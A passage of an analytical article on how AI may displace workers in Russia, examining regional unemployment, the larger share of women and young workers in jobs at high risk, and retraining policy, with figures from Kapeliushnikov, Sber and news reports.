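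The vacancies may also be far from the workers who lose their jobs. Unemployment in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.8% in Moscow, 10.9% in Dagestan and 26% in Ingushetia, so a national labour shortage does little to help a shop assistant in Dagestan who can't afford to rent a flat in Moscow. Govorit Moskva reported that in September 2026 the lowest rates were in regions such as Kaluga, at 0.8%, and Nizhny Novgorod, at 0.9%. Office staff are better placed to find work because more of them live in cities. In Kapeliushnikov's data, 13.6% of urban jobs are at high risk from AI, compared with 6.5% of rural ones. An accountant can also work remotely for a firm in another region, but AI is best at work that can be done entirely on a screen.

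The replaced worker most likely to move to another job is a young shop assistant in a city with low unemployment who can take warehouse or delivery work at similar pay. A bookkeeper in her fifties in a small town is least likely to move, because she would probably have to accept less money or harder work and may refuse both.

### Women, men and beginners

Kapeliushnikov finds that 16.8% of women's jobs are at high risk from AI, compared with 7.4% of men's. His figures imply that women hold about 49% of all jobs but 68% of those at high risk. He rates 57.5% of men's jobs as facing no risk, compared with 40.0% of women's.

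This gap comes almost entirely from the kinds of jobs women hold. When Kapeliushnikov compares men and women of similar age and education in the same broad occupations and industries, the gap shrinks to about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. The group Sber considers replaceable probably leans at least as heavily towards women, because it includes shop assistants, most of whom are women in Russia, as well as accountants and secretaries.

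Many of the vacancies, by contrast, are in fields where men do most of the work, such as construction and freight. Russia banned women from driving larger lorries for a living until 2021. Labour rules still bar women from repeatedly lifting more than 7 kilograms throughout a shift, which excludes them from some warehouse work. Long shifts and months away on building sites also suit few people who look after children. Health care is a more natural choice and is short of staff, but training as a nurse takes about three years at a medical college.

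Women also take a month longer than men to find work. Even with the maximum three months of severance pay, a woman who needed the average 5.7 months would have to live on savings, her family's income and any unemployment benefit for the other 2.7 months.

On the day Prime published Isakov's reassurance about unemployment, his colleague Alexander Vedyakhin told a forum in Tyumen that AI was replacing graduates and junior specialists first, according to NewsProm.ru. He called this a paradox, because without juniors there will be no experienced professionals later. Both claims can be true, since companies that stop hiring juniors barely affect the national unemployment rate. But RIA Novosti reported that people under 25 already made up 29.2% of the unemployed in August 2026, while those aged 50 and over made up 19.4%. In Kapeliushnikov's data, workers in their twenties also have the largest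 share of jobs at high risk, at 16.4%, though they have the most time to retrain and the most to gain from it.

### Other views and policy

Kapeliushnikov calls fears of very high unemployment unfounded, partly because of slow adoption. He also expects the people most exposed to AI to adapt more easily, since they tend to be educated and in a strong position on the labour market. He estimates that AI could completely take over only 0.8% of jobs, or about 600,000, and that Russia could absorb the displaced workers even if the true number were several times higher. His point about education is less reassuring for the workers the job-task study counts as replaceable, because many of them work in shops.

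He concludes that the state has no reason to single out groups by sex or age, and that any support should go to the few occupations at high risk. That is sensible, since a programme for all women would mostly reach people whose jobs AI doesn't threaten. Retraining schemes would still have to take account of who works in those occupations, because few bookkeepers in their fifties, for example, would sign up for a welding course.

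Sergey Roshchin expects people who use AI to displace those who can't. That is a good reason to learn it, but it is little help in estimating how many jobs will remain. If an accounts department of ten needs only six people once it has AI, the six who use it best will probably stay. Even if all ten learn to use it, four will lose their jobs unless the company finds more work for them.

The trade unions want the state and employers to plan in advance how to adapt the labour market, including retraining as well as layoffs, according to www1.ru. The best reason to agree with them is that Russian employers generally have to give only two months' notice of redundancy, which is too short to learn most trades. A plan would also cost little if AI spread slowly. Other experts want schools to teach children to work with AI from an early age, according to Vyzhutovich's column in Rossiyskaya Gazeta,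 but that would not help people who are already 45.

Semyon Novoprudsky, a columnist for the radio station Business FM, is far more worried, and warns in *Time Instead of Money* (2026) that the drive to put AI into every business to cut costs and free up working time could become the most serious threat to economies and daily life in recent history. Governments, including Russia's, are promoting that drive. The threat could materialize if companies across the country cut wages so fast that their customers could no longer afford their products. Sber's case for a gentle adjustment doesn't address this risk. But few Russian companies use AI and unemployment is 2.2%, so the country is a long way from that situation.

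The government's national project on personnel, which began in January 2025, pays for retraining through the state employment service, but most unemployed people never register there. According to Strategy Partners, an order of 24 May 2025 provides retraining centres, job fairs and free college places for returning soldiers. Some regions require, or plan to require, employers to reserve jobs for veterans, which leaves fewer vacancies for everyone else.

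Meduza's summary of the job-task study includes no recommendations. In June, Isakov wanted an early discussion of AI's effect on employment so that Russia could find preventive solutions, and wanted workers to move readily into growing sectors. A bookkeeper earning 69,000 rubles a month would probably need somebody to pay her while she trains for such a move. A growing company has little reason to do so if it can hire someone who already has the skills.
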